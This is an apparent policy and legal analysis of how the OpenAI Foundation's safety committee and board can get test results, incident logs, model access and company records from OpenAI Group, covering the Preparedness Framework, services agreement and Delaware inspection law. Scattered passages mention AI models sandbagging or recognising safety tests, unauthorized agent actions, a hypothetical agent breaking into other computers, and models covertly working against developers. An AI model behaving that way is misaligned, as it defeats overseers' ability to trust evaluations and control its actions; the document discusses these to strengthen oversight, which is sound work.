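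Even for a release, the approval right is useful only if the company has to wait for an answer. Some contracts treat approval as given if the other party doesn't object within a few days. If this contract has such a clause, managers could delay answering the committee's questions until the deadline passed. The committee would then have to object formally whenever it wanted more information.

The committee must also be willing to withhold approval, which presumably takes a majority vote. If the other 2024 members were still serving when Christiano joined in September 2026, three of the five members also sat on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano would need at least one of their votes. But each of those three can also demand company records as a director, so a united committee can ask for the same document both as a committee and through those directors.

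In 2025, Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the Foundation's warrant, which rewards growth in the share price, might bias the committee's decisions toward speed. This seems unlikely to matter much for a single release, since a few weeks' delay makes little difference over the warrant's 15-year period. It could matter more if the committee were considering a long halt that would threaten the company's growth.

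### How test results reach the committee before a release

The main guide to what the committee should ask for is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for testing models and deciding whether they are safe enough to deploy. The latest published version appears to be version 2, dated 15 April 2025.

That version may not last long. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing framework to classify the company's newest model. In late October, OpenAI revised a different document, the Model Spec, which sets out how models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model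 guidelines*.

The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

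Before a release, the process runs as follows:

1. The company decides whether the framework covers the model. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as older models if the conditions of their use change significantly. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company, settles doubtful cases.
2. Staff run automated tests of the three capabilities. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available supporting software, in order to find out what a determined attacker could do with it.
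3. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as tests by outside experts.
4. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report. This covers the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the risk that remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger protections.
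5. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendation.
6. The safety committee oversees leadership's decision.

The committee sees the evidence last, after other people have condensed it several times. An entry in a team's log may become a sentence in the Capabilities Report or be left out. The report leads to a recommendation, which managers may reduce to a few slides for the committee. If members ask only for "the evaluation results", they may get the slides.

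The committee would do better to ask for the two reports by name, along with the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, which OpenAI has committed to document. It should also ask whether leadership rejected any of the group's recommendations and whether the group wanted further tests that nobody ran. It should ask, too, whether the model showed signs of sandbagging, which means performing differently in a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI studies sandbagging but has set no High or Critical threshold for it, even though it can make a reassuring test score meaningless.

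Any employee may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. The committee should insist on at least as much information as an employee can get.

Members should look closely whenever the company has lowered its own requirements. The framework allows this if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. A release with weaker safeguards than before could then comply with the framework. The committee could still refuse it under paragraph 11, so it has good reason to ask for the evidence about the competitor.

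The committee may also want to ask who now writes the reports. According to Lopatto and Field, Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that a preparedness team dealt with the framework. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The committee can settle the question without relying on press reports by asking who compiled the latest Capabilities Report and whom they report to.

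### The right to require reports in Appendix B

The closest thing the committee has to a general right to information is in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework. The appendix gives the committee visibility into the company's processes and lets it review decisions. The committee can also require reports and information from OpenAI's leadership as necessary for the board's oversight role. This power isn't limited to models awaiting release, so on its face it would cover the incident log.

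Appendix B is part of a company policy, so the Foundation could enforce it in court only if a contract, such as the one creating the approval right, required the company to follow it. The wording also dates from before the recapitalization, when OpenAI's "Board" meant the nonprofit's board; the company now has its own board. And the company is rewriting the whole document, so it could remove or narrow the sentence.

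The committee has a good argument that the company needs its approval for the new version, because a decision about how to test models and when to release them is plainly a company action relating to safety and security. If members accept that argument, they can refuse to approve a draft that leaves out their right to require information. They could also ask the Foundation to put that right in a contract, so that the company could not remove it by revising a policy.

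### Training, testing and internal use

Unlike a release, which is a clear decision with a date, training is a long process that may produce no single decision for the committee to approve. The company starts a run, adjusts it, stops it when something breaks and starts it again. The committee cannot withhold approval if nobody regards any of these steps as needing it.

The Preparedness Framework covers some models that the company has not released, including important new agents for internal use that substantially advance what AI systems can do. If the company expects a model to pose a severe risk before release, it can also choose a point during development to apply the framework. A model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, and the company must halt development until it has specified them. Leadership's decisions in these cases should come under the committee's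 oversight, just as release decisions do.

All of this depends on the company first concluding that a model is powerful enough, and on a very high threshold for harm. If an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, the break-in could be the most useful warning the committee ever gets, even if the damage comes nowhere near hundreds of billions of dollars.

Testing is a particular difficulty because the framework treats it mainly as a source of evidence about later risks, but a test can itself be dangerous. Not For Private Gain dates the agents' message board to 12 May 2026, the day Kolter testified about delays. A committee that waited for a release review would have learned about the message board late, if at all.

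The committee has several ways to get information earlier, though each is open to argument. One is to announce that it won't approve any model without a full account of incidents during training. Managers who want to release a model would then have a reason to keep good records while training it. But the account may arrive after the harm has occurred, and the condition doesn't affect models that the company intends only for its own researchers.

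The committee could also use paragraph 11 to require incident reports within, say, 24 hours as a safety measure. This requirement is much milder than halting a release, the most drastic measure the paragraph mentions, and paragraph 9 expressly includes model development in the committee's oversight. The company might still object that paragraph 11 doesn't cover training, but that objection is weak against a reporting requirement, though it would be reasonable against an order to shut down a training run.

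More aggressively, the committee could delay a release that is ready until the company answers questions about a different model in training. This would be easy to defend if both models used the same testing systems or had the same fault. If they had nothing in common, the company could fairly complain that the committee was using its right to approve one release to get information about an unrelated model.

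### The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new policy did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

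| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2025 | May 2026 |
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on severe risks | Compliance with Californian and European rules |
| Models | Planned releases, important internal agents and some models in development | Mainly models in external use; internal use in some cases where a model might circumvent oversight |
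| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main subjects | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Safety committee's role | Oversees leadership's decisions; can require reports and information | Sees material updates to the framework |
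| Penalty for breach | None under the framework itself | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. That is fair on internal models and the safety committee. But the newer document applies to much smaller disasters, and its main risks include loss of control, which the older one mostly leaves to further research.

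The committee's main problem is that the policy with legal penalties gives it the smaller role. Material updates must go to the committee "for oversight", but OpenAI's legal department runs the process, and the updates don't need the committee's approval. The policy doesn't require the company to send the committee the results for a particular model.

When staff find a possible safety incident, they assess how serious it is, notify "appropriate internal teams" and consider whether the law requires a report to the authorities. These steps don't include the committee either, so a regulator could receive a report about a dangerous model while the Foundation heard nothing from the team that wrote it. The committee should ask for a copy of each report on the day the company files it. It would be hard for the company to argue that a report is too sensitive for the committee after sending it to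 a government.

The newer framework refers readers to Appendix B of the older one for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. California might argue that this reference makes the committee's right to require information part of the policy that SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow. But one cross-reference is weak support for a penalty, and the committee would be unwise to depend on it.

### What the unpublished consent and contract would settle

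The most important unanswered question is what counts as "safety and security". The release of a model that can carry out cyberattacks clearly does. A contract with the Pentagon is harder to classify, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee reviewed the one OpenAI signed in February 2026. It could also be unclear whether the term covers a reorganization of the company's safety teams or a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

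OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the phrase. Kolter, who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that its concerns went well beyond existential risks, to the full range of safety and security issues that widely used AI systems raise. That is a broad view, but his statement in an interview doesn't bind the company.

Whether the company can classify the Pentagon contract as an ordinary commercial matter affects every right in this section. If it can, it doesn't need the committee's approval, so the committee can't withhold approval until it gets information. The mission-only rule also wouldn't apply, so the company's directors could consider revenue when deciding how to answer the committee's questions.

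The committee may be able to get around this partly through paragraph 8, which treats all the committee's actions and decisions as safety and security issues. The committee might therefore bring a subject within the rule just by taking it up. But members must be acting "in their capacities as such", which presumably means within the authority that the September 2024 consent gives them.

The two texts should also answer more practical questions:

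- Does the company need approval only for a release, or also to begin a training run, use a model internally or resume testing after an incident?
- Must it send the committee specified documents, and how long before a decision?
- If the committee doesn't reply in time, may the company go ahead?
- Can the chair ask for information alone, or does a request need a majority vote?
- Can the company act first and seek approval later in an emergency?
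- Would the approval right continue unchanged after a stock-market listing?

A Foundation director who doesn't know the answers should get both texts from the Foundation's files before the next release review. If the contract contains a clear right to documents, the committee can ask for the incident log directly, without waiting for a release that it can delay.

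## Access to models, research and staff

Under the services agreement, the company must give the Foundation models, research and employees' time when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. The Foundation may not need to wait for a board meeting or a release to ask for them. The agreement is unpublished, but paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's memorandum sets out what it must contain.

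Paragraph 13 gives the Foundation an unusual advantage because the Foundation's own board decides what it needs if the two entities can't agree. The Foundation can clearly use the access to run charitable programs. The main doubt is whether it can also use the access to oversee the company, which the company could dispute.

### What paragraph 13 requires

The company must provide the Foundation with "personnel and/or resources". The list covers advanced research, intellectual property, operational and programmatic support, the company's employees, and products and platforms, including AI models, APIs (interfaces through which other software can use a model) and related tools. It begins "including but not limited to", so the Foundation can also ask for things that aren't on it, such as computing time.

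The list doesn't mention test results or company records. A safety evaluation of a new model is surely advanced research, so the Foundation should be able to get the results. The log of unauthorized actions by AI agents is a harder case because it is an operational record. The Foundation could argue that the log counts as a resource, or ask for time with the employee who keeps it.

The Foundation is entitled only to what it "reasonably requires" to support its mission. It doesn't have to show that it couldn't do its work without the access, but curiosity alone isn't enough. A request for a year of the company's internal messages would probably fail if one team's messages from one week would answer the question. Both entities must also act reasonably and with the intent of advancing the mission, so an embarrassing answer isn't a valid reason for a manager to refuse a request.

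The company must provide all this "without compensation", so it can't charge the Foundation even if testing an advanced model uses a lot of expensive computing. Cost still matters indirectly, because the paragraph covers only "reasonable" services and resources. A request that tied up much of the company's computing capacity for a month might not qualify.

Arrangements for access to research and intellectual property must preserve the value of that property. This is reasonable, since a trade secret can lose its legal protection if its owner is careless with it. The condition governs how the company gives access but doesn't let it refuse. The company could require visitors to sign confidentiality agreements, work on its premises and take away no copy of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. The condition doesn't mention access to employees, but interviews can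 also reveal trade secrets, and a court would probably allow sensible precautions for them too.

If the Foundation and OpenAI Group fail to agree, the Foundation board's determination of what it reasonably requires "shall control". In effect, the Foundation decides how much it needs and OpenAI Group pays for it. However, the rule applies only once the two are "unable to reach agreement", and the paragraph sets no deadline. OpenAI Group could delay the decision until after a release by continuing to offer talks, so the Foundation should put a date in its request.

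The decision belongs to the Foundation's full board, unless the board has delegated it to the safety committee, and most of the board's members are shared directors. The decision can be challenged. Under Delaware law, anyone with discretion under a contract is expected to use it in good faith, and because the contract says "reasonably", a court could ask what grounds the board had, so the directors should write their reasons down.

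The company can't end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. Unlike the power to appoint directors, this protection doesn't depend on the Foundation's Class N stock, so the Foundation should keep its access even if it gives up control of the company.

The paragraph doesn't mention amendments to the services agreement. Both parties would normally have to agree to an amendment, but that is less of a safeguard when they share so many directors. The paragraph also doesn't require anyone to send California the agreement or any changes to it, although paragraph 9 requires this for the approval contract. The two entities could therefore narrow the services agreement without anyone outside finding out.

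### The shorter Delaware summary

The Delaware Department of Justice described the matching commitment in one sentence, writing that the Foundation "will have access" to the same research, technology, support and employees with the intent of advancing the mission. The description contains no reasonableness test or condition about intellectual property, and it omits supply free of charge, the rule on disputes and the bar on termination.

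The unqualified promise comes from a press release summarizing paragraph 11 of the Delaware statement. The California wording is a better basis for a request because it leaves the decision to the Foundation's board, which matters more than the promise's lack of a reasonableness test.

According to the same announcement, Delaware's attorney general wanted to put the safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, keep the Foundation in control, and have the Foundation treated fairly, "both financially and in terms of access to OpenAI's technology". She grouped access with the Foundation's financial stake and listed control separately, which is some evidence that the access was not meant for oversight.

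### Whether the mission includes oversight

On the narrow reading, paragraph 13 lets a charity use the technology of the business it controls. If the Foundation wanted to build a tool for Alzheimer's researchers, the company would have to lend it a model and some engineers. The phrase "operational and programmatic support" fits this reading, since one would use it about payroll and grants. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter five months before the memorandum that the new structure would give the nonprofit technological and financial resources "to support programs that scale the benefits of AI".

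The memorandum's layout also helps the company's case. Paragraphs 9 to 11 deal with safety oversight, and paragraph 10 lists what the committee's chair will receive. That list would seem pointless if the Foundation could already demand everything under paragraph 13.

On the broad reading, the Foundation's mission includes overseeing the company, so its access extends to unreleased models, evaluation data and interviews with researchers. Paragraph 13 refers to the Foundation's "Mission", not its programs, and Delaware's account of that mission includes the "safe development" of artificial general intelligence. Since the Foundation controls a company trying to build it, checking how the company does so is part of that mission. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, the Foundation expressly keeps "control and oversight".

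The mention of advanced research also supports the broad reading, because most charitable programs can manage with products already on sale. Not For Private Gain took that view in November 2025, describing the paragraph as giving the nonprofit access to the information it needs to advance its mission.

The argument from paragraph 10 also has a good answer, which is that an overseer can use two kinds of access. The chair receives board papers automatically, without giving a reason, while under paragraph 13 the Foundation has to ask and show a reasonable need.

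The broad reading fits the wording better, though the narrow one may be closer to what OpenAI intended when it negotiated the terms. Delaware courts usually give clear wording priority over evidence from negotiations, while California courts are more willing to consider that evidence. It is not publicly known which state's law governs the services agreement.

The rule on disputes may matter more than either reading. The Foundation's board can't determine what it needs to support the mission without deciding what the mission involves. The company could argue that the rule covers only quantities, such as how many engineers a program needs, but that argument seems weak because the Foundation's directors are the people legally responsible for its mission.

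The Foundation could also avoid the argument by requesting access for safety researchers it funds. Its AI resilience grant program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants in June 2026 for work that included model safety, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Safety researchers funded by the program might reasonably need an unreleased model, and supporting them would be charitable work even on the narrow reading. But academic researchers usually want to publish, which may take a year, while the safety committee needs an answer before a release.

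The unpublished agreement might settle whether the safety committee can use this access. If it names the committee as a user, the company has little basis for refusing. If it limits support to "charitable programs", managers will rely on that wording to refuse the committee, although the agreement would then arguably fall short of what OpenAI promised California. The agreement may also cap staff hours or computing, name the official who must answer requests, set a deadline for answers, and specify whether outside contractors count as part of the Foundation.

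### A request for outside evaluators

Suppose the safety committee suspects that a new model behaved well in the company's tests because it recognized them as tests. The committee wants two outside evaluators to examine the unreleased model for three weeks and to interview the team that ran the tests.

The right belongs to the Foundation as a corporation, so if Kolter alone sends a letter, OpenAI Group might reply that he isn't entitled to ask. The committee should have the Foundation's board, or an officer the board has authorized, send the request. Paragraph 13 gives access to the Foundation and doesn't mention third parties, but it doesn't limit the Foundation to using its own employees. The Foundation should therefore hire the evaluators itself and name them as its representatives.

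The letter should show which words in the paragraph cover each item. The model falls under "artificial intelligence models", the earlier test results under "advanced research", and the evaluation team under "employees of the PBC". The company could object on several grounds.

| Objection | How strong it is |
|---|---|
| Oversight isn't charitable work | Arguable, but the Foundation's board decides what its mission requires |
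| An unreleased model isn't a "product" | Weak: it is also advanced research, and the list isn't exhaustive |
| The evaluators could leak trade secrets | A reason for confidentiality agreements and on-site work, not for refusal |
| One of them also works for a competitor | Strong: the Foundation should replace that person |
| The model is dangerous to test | A reason for strict isolation, and also a reason to want the test |
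| Three weeks would delay the launch | Weak: on a safety issue the company's directors can't consider lost revenue |
| Other outsiders are already testing it | Depends on what they are testing and what the Foundation will see |

The last objection has become realistic. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot with four research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the project, these organizations can get source code, training and evaluation data, and versions of a model saved during training, and can talk with the researchers responsible. Apollo is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, which is close to what the committee wants to know.

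The pilot helps the Foundation in one way, because the company can hardly claim that outsiders can't safely use an unreleased model after agreeing to let Apollo do so. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is sending six people for four months, so a request to send two people for three weeks is modest by comparison.

But the four assessors work on terms they agreed with the company. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to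 talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for such programs, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, as thezvi notes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential material from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. These limits make some sense for public reports, but much less for a confidential report to the body that controls the company. The Foundation should resist them if managers offer its evaluators the same contract.

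The committee could ask for the assessors' unredacted findings and the evidence behind them before it asks for new tests. Reviewing these would take less work than new testing and might answer the question. If Apollo's work won't finish until after the launch, the committee has a good reason to want its own evaluators.

Staff may be afraid to speak openly in interviews, and a contract can only partly solve this. In October 2026 three safety employees wrote to the committee, a week after OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and accused them of sharing it with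 an outside safety organization.

Whichever account is right, a researcher who knows about the dismissals may be cautious when two strangers ask what went wrong in a test. The Foundation should therefore ask the company to confirm in writing that it has authorized the interviews, that managers won't attend, and that nobody will suffer for answering honestly. An interview under the services agreement would at least follow an established procedure, which gives the employee some protection.

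If the company offers one week of testing and no interviews, the Foundation can accept, bargain or put the matter to its board. If all eleven directors vote, the full request needs six votes. The committee would supply five if it is united and its other 2024 members still serve, so it would have to persuade one more shared director. Altman should not vote, because he would be judging a refusal by his own managers. The resolution should specify the version of the model, the length of the tests and the people to interview, so that the company can't technically comply while providing something less useful.

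If the board approves the request, the company has to provide the access, and continuing to refuse would breach the contract, assuming the services agreement follows paragraph 13. Meanwhile, the committee could use its approval right to hold the release until the evaluators finish.

### Who would use the access

The evaluators would leave after three weeks. Someone at the Foundation has to choose them, write their instructions, understand their report and later check whether the company fixed the problems they found. It isn't clear who would do this.

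In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. That month it named a chief financial officer, Robert Kaiden, and a director of operations, Jeff Arnold, and said it was looking for an executive director. The other senior people it has announced run grant programs. One of them, the OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba, would presumably understand an evaluation report, but he leads the grantmaking on AI resilience.

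Inside Philanthropy reported in June that the executive director's post was still empty, and Not For Private Gain found no chief executive in September. That month, the front page of the OpenAI Foundation's website listed three priority programs: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. It also linked to a recruitment post from August, so more hiring may have followed, but the Foundation doesn't appear to have announced any hires for oversight.

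Neither entity appears to have answered the criticism directly. The closest thing to a reply is Christiano's appointment to the safety committee, which came after Not For Private Gain compiled its list of directors. Christiano wrote that he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance" to the committee, and he could certainly design the tests in the example. But he and Kolter both have other jobs and are unlikely to have three weeks free to supervise evaluators.

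Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13, partly because of the missing staff. But the fault may lie with the Foundation's board instead. The company has to supply what the Foundation reasonably requires, and it hasn't refused an oversight team if the Foundation has never asked for one. No public evidence shows whether anyone has asked.

Cost isn't a convincing reason for the Foundation not to hire specialists. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Ten specialists at $1 million each, a generous estimate even for people who could work at an AI company, would cost at most 1% of that.

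Paragraph 13 also entitles the Foundation to borrow the company's employees free of charge. Borrowed engineers would know the company's systems and could start quickly. But they would be checking the work of colleagues and managers to whom they would soon return, and those hoping for promotion would have a reason to be lenient. The Foundation would do better to borrow people to explain systems and run equipment, and to hire its own staff to interpret the results. In 2025 Not For Private Gain recommended full-time staff and consulting experts for the committee, arguing that part-time directors can't realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees by themselves. No such consultants are publicly known.

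The Foundation also needs its own lawyer to draft a demand under paragraph 13 and judge the company's objections, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the Foundation has one. The need became more urgent when California sued both entities in November 2026. If the Foundation's best defense is that the company never told it about the danger, the two can't comfortably share a lawyer.

An executive director from outside the company could make these requests routine. Until the board appoints one, Bret Taylor may well sign the letter asking the company for outside evaluators, and he also chairs the company's board.

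## Comparison with an ordinary controlling shareholder

Many Delaware corporations have a controlling shareholder, such as a parent company, a founder or an investment fund. Delaware's inspection statute gives that shareholder no more rights than it gives the holder of a single share. A parent that owns 60% of a business still tends to know a great deal about it, because it appoints the directors, negotiates contracts, runs a reporting system and can replace people who withhold information from it.

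The OpenAI Foundation can use some of these methods, and it has rights over safety that few parent companies have sought. But its control comes from Class N stock rather than a majority of the equity. It also seems to lack the departments and reporting lines through which most parents learn about their subsidiaries.

### Inspection under section 220

Any stockholder can ask to inspect a corporation's records under section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law. Delaware rewrote the section in March 2025 to narrow what stockholders can get. *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026), a law-firm article that welcomes the changes, explains that requests for emails and texts had turned many inspections into disputes lasting months.

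The new text of section 220 seems settled for now. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld other parts of the same legislation in February 2026, but nobody had challenged the section 220 changes in that case. The 2026 amendments to the corporation law changed three other sections (Richards, Layton & Finger, *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, 2026).

A stockholder starts by sending the corporation a written demand under oath. The statute, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the stockholder to act in good faith and for a proper purpose. The demand must describe the purpose and the records sought with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

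Courts are strict about the formalities of inspection demands. In *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc* (Mitchell, 2026), a magistrate of the Court of Chancery accepted only one of four demands from a healthcare consultant, who had sent two before he owned any shares and a third without swearing to it. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) refused stockholders of FloSports an inspection partly because they had signed their sworn statements two weeks before the demand and there was no evidence that the demand's text had stayed the same.

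A proper purpose is one reasonably related to the stockholder's interest as a stockholder. Valuing shares qualifies, and so does investigating mismanagement if there is a credible basis for suspecting it. Delaware courts call this standard the lowest burden of proof in their law, and a March 2026 ruling against Paramount made it a little easier to meet. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) reports that stockholders can rely on "sufficiently reliable hearsay" and, in exceptional circumstances, on evidence that emerges after the demand. The justices split 3–2 (Rosenello and Brown, *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision*). A press report about a dangerous model might therefore support a demand, if a court found the report reliable enough.

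A court is less certain to accept safety for its own sake as a purpose for inspecting records. In Pillsbury v. Honeywell (1971), Minnesota's Supreme Court, applying Delaware law, refused to give a shareholder Honeywell's records on weapons production. He had bought his shares to stop the company making bombs, and the court thought his concern was political and unrelated to his investment.

The Foundation has a better case for seeing company records than an ordinary controlling shareholder, because the company is a public benefit corporation whose certificate states the mission. The Foundation also uses its Class N stock to choose the directors, so it can say it wants the records to decide whether they should stay. In Pershing Square v. Ceridian (2007), the Court of Chancery accepted that a stockholder can have a proper interest in whether someone is suitable to be a director, though it still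 denied the stockholder access to the records.

### The closed list of records

A stockholder with a proper purpose can see the list of stockholders and nine categories of "books and records":

- the certificate of incorporation;
- the current bylaws;
- minutes of stockholder meetings, and written consents, from the last three years;
- communications to stockholders generally from the last three years;
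- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of their actions;
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with actions it took;
- annual financial statements for the last three years;
- agreements under section 122(18), which lets a corporation grant stockholders certain control rights by contract;
- independence questionnaires that directors and officers have completed.

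The Foundation could use this list to get the company's unpublished bylaws. The questionnaires may also be useful, since they should show what directors such as Bret Taylor and David Vélez told the company about their own firms' business with OpenAI.

The contract that creates the safety committee's approval right may be on the list too. Section 122(18) covers contracts that require a stockholder's approval for corporate actions, and this one appears to do that. The Foundation should already have a copy, but on this reading Microsoft or an employee with shares could demand one. The company might argue that it signed the contract under some other power. Even if it lost, it could impose reasonable confidentiality restrictions, so the text might not become public.

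A shareholder can inspect a subsidiary's records if the company has them or could use its control to obtain them, so the company cannot defeat a demand by keeping its papers in OpenAI OpCo, LLC. The shareholder is still limited to the same nine categories of records.

### Why a raw safety evaluation is usually off the list

A raw safety evaluation consists of the prompts, outputs, scores and logs from testing a model. None of the nine categories specifically covers these records, so a stockholder can normally inspect them only if the company's board or one of its committees received them in connection with an action the directors took.

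The World Class Health case is the closest comparison. The consultant, Thomas Keesling, wanted investor presentations, emails and personnel files. Mitchell ordered the company to produce presentations that had gone to the board when it approved two rounds of financing, but not investor communications or personnel files that the board had never considered. The board's only member was also the chief executive and had probably seen much of the other material in that job. This suggests that a test result Sam Altman reads as chief executive does not become a board paper just because he is also a director.

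Suppose OpenAI's testers produce a file of several thousand pages, and the company's board receives a ten-page summary before voting on a release. A stockholder could inspect the summary but not the file.

Even the summary might not be on the list if the directors didn't vote. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership approves a release and the Foundation's safety committee oversees the decision. If the company's board only listened to a briefing, a stockholder would have to argue that listening counted as a board action. The minutes would be available either way, so the stockholder could at least find out that the briefing took place.

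Papers that managers send to the safety committee don't count, because that committee belongs to the Foundation's board and the statute refers to committees of the corporation's own board. This makes no difference to the Foundation, which already has those papers, but it matters to the company's other stockholders.

### The narrow route to other records

A stockholder who wants records outside the list must show a compelling need for them and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are necessary and essential to their purpose. In *Robert F. Moran v. UNATION, Inc* (Wright, 2025), a magistrate interpreted these terms to mean that the records must be pivotal to the stockholder's purpose and the information must be unavailable from the listed records or anywhere else. But the stockholder doesn't have to identify each document by author, date and subject line, which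 an outsider could rarely do.

If the company has no minutes or annual accounts, the court can order the nearest equivalent on easier terms. This exception doesn't cover materials for the board, so a stockholder can't use it to get an evaluation that the board should have received but didn't.

| Case | Start | Magistrate's decision | Records outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran v. Unation | Demand on 2 May 2025 | 22 December 2025 | Granted after the company failed to defend the case |
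| Mu v. GenScript | Lawsuit on 23 May 2025 | 6 February 2026 | Refused |
| City of Pontiac v. Dayforce | First demand on 30 September 2025 | 6 August 2026 | Refused for informal messages about the chief executive's future job |
| Keesling v. World Class Health | Valid demand on 26 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 | Refused for emails and internal files |

Robert Moran was the largest outside stockholder and former chief executive of Unation, an events company. He got nearly everything he asked for, but only because the company didn't defend itself and the court took his allegations as true. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Yingjun (Forest) Mu v. GenScript Corporation* (2026), the stockholder lost after asking for bank statements, wire confirmations and invoices.

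A stockholder can obtain records even when the company contests the request. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) reports that another magistrate, ruling after a trial in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Peter J. Trematerra v. The Affinity Project, Inc* (2025), specified further records that the stockholder could use to value a company. Valuation is a favorable case for the stockholder because the documents needed for the calculation are fairly easy to identify.

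The Dayforce decision is more worrying for anyone who wants test data. Dayforce, a payroll software company, had agreed to a $12.3 billion sale, and stockholders suspected that it had misled them about when its chief executive discussed staying on. In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc* (Mitchell, 2026), the magistrate found a credible basis for their suspicion but refused to order Dayforce to produce informal messages on the subject, because the minutes, presentations and public statements already gave the stockholders enough to investigate.

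OpenAI Group could likewise argue that the board's ten-page summary of a cyber evaluation is enough. A stockholder could reply that only the raw results show whether the summary is accurate. That reply should be stronger if there is some evidence that the summary is wrong, such as a tester's complaint. But none of these cases involved safety testing, and the court's judges can review magistrates' reports, so the law could still develop in either direction.

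Delay is a bigger obstacle than any of this. The company has five business days to reply to a demand, and if it refuses or stays silent, the stockholder can sue in the Court of Chancery. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* calls the waiting period "nonnegotiable", and a stockholder who sues too early can lose the case for that reason alone. The court aims to resolve these cases in 60 to 90 days, but the four in the table took between seven and eleven months. Even the undefended case took more than seven months.

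### How controlling shareholders get information in practice

A controlling shareholder rarely needs section 220, because the directors it elects can inspect far more than it can and are often allowed to share what they learn with it. It may also have a contractual right to information.

Investors in private companies commonly sign an investors' rights agreement. The National Venture Capital Association's model agreement gives larger investors regular financial statements and a budget, and lets them visit the company, examine its books and talk to its officers at reasonable times. The company may withhold information whose disclosure would endanger legal privilege, and trade secrets that aren't covered by an acceptable confidentiality agreement. The information rights end when the company lists its shares.

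In KT4 Partners v. Palantir (2019), KT4, an early investor in the data company Palantir, had an agreement of this kind that gave it rights to information and inspection. When KT4 tried to use those rights, Palantir and other investors removed them by amending the agreement. KT4 then relied on section 220, and Delaware's Supreme Court allowed it some emails because Palantir had conducted important business informally. Those emails would be harder to get under the 2025 version of section 220.

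The case shows why it matters who can change a contract. This also matters for the services agreement, which the Foundation and the company could presumably amend together.

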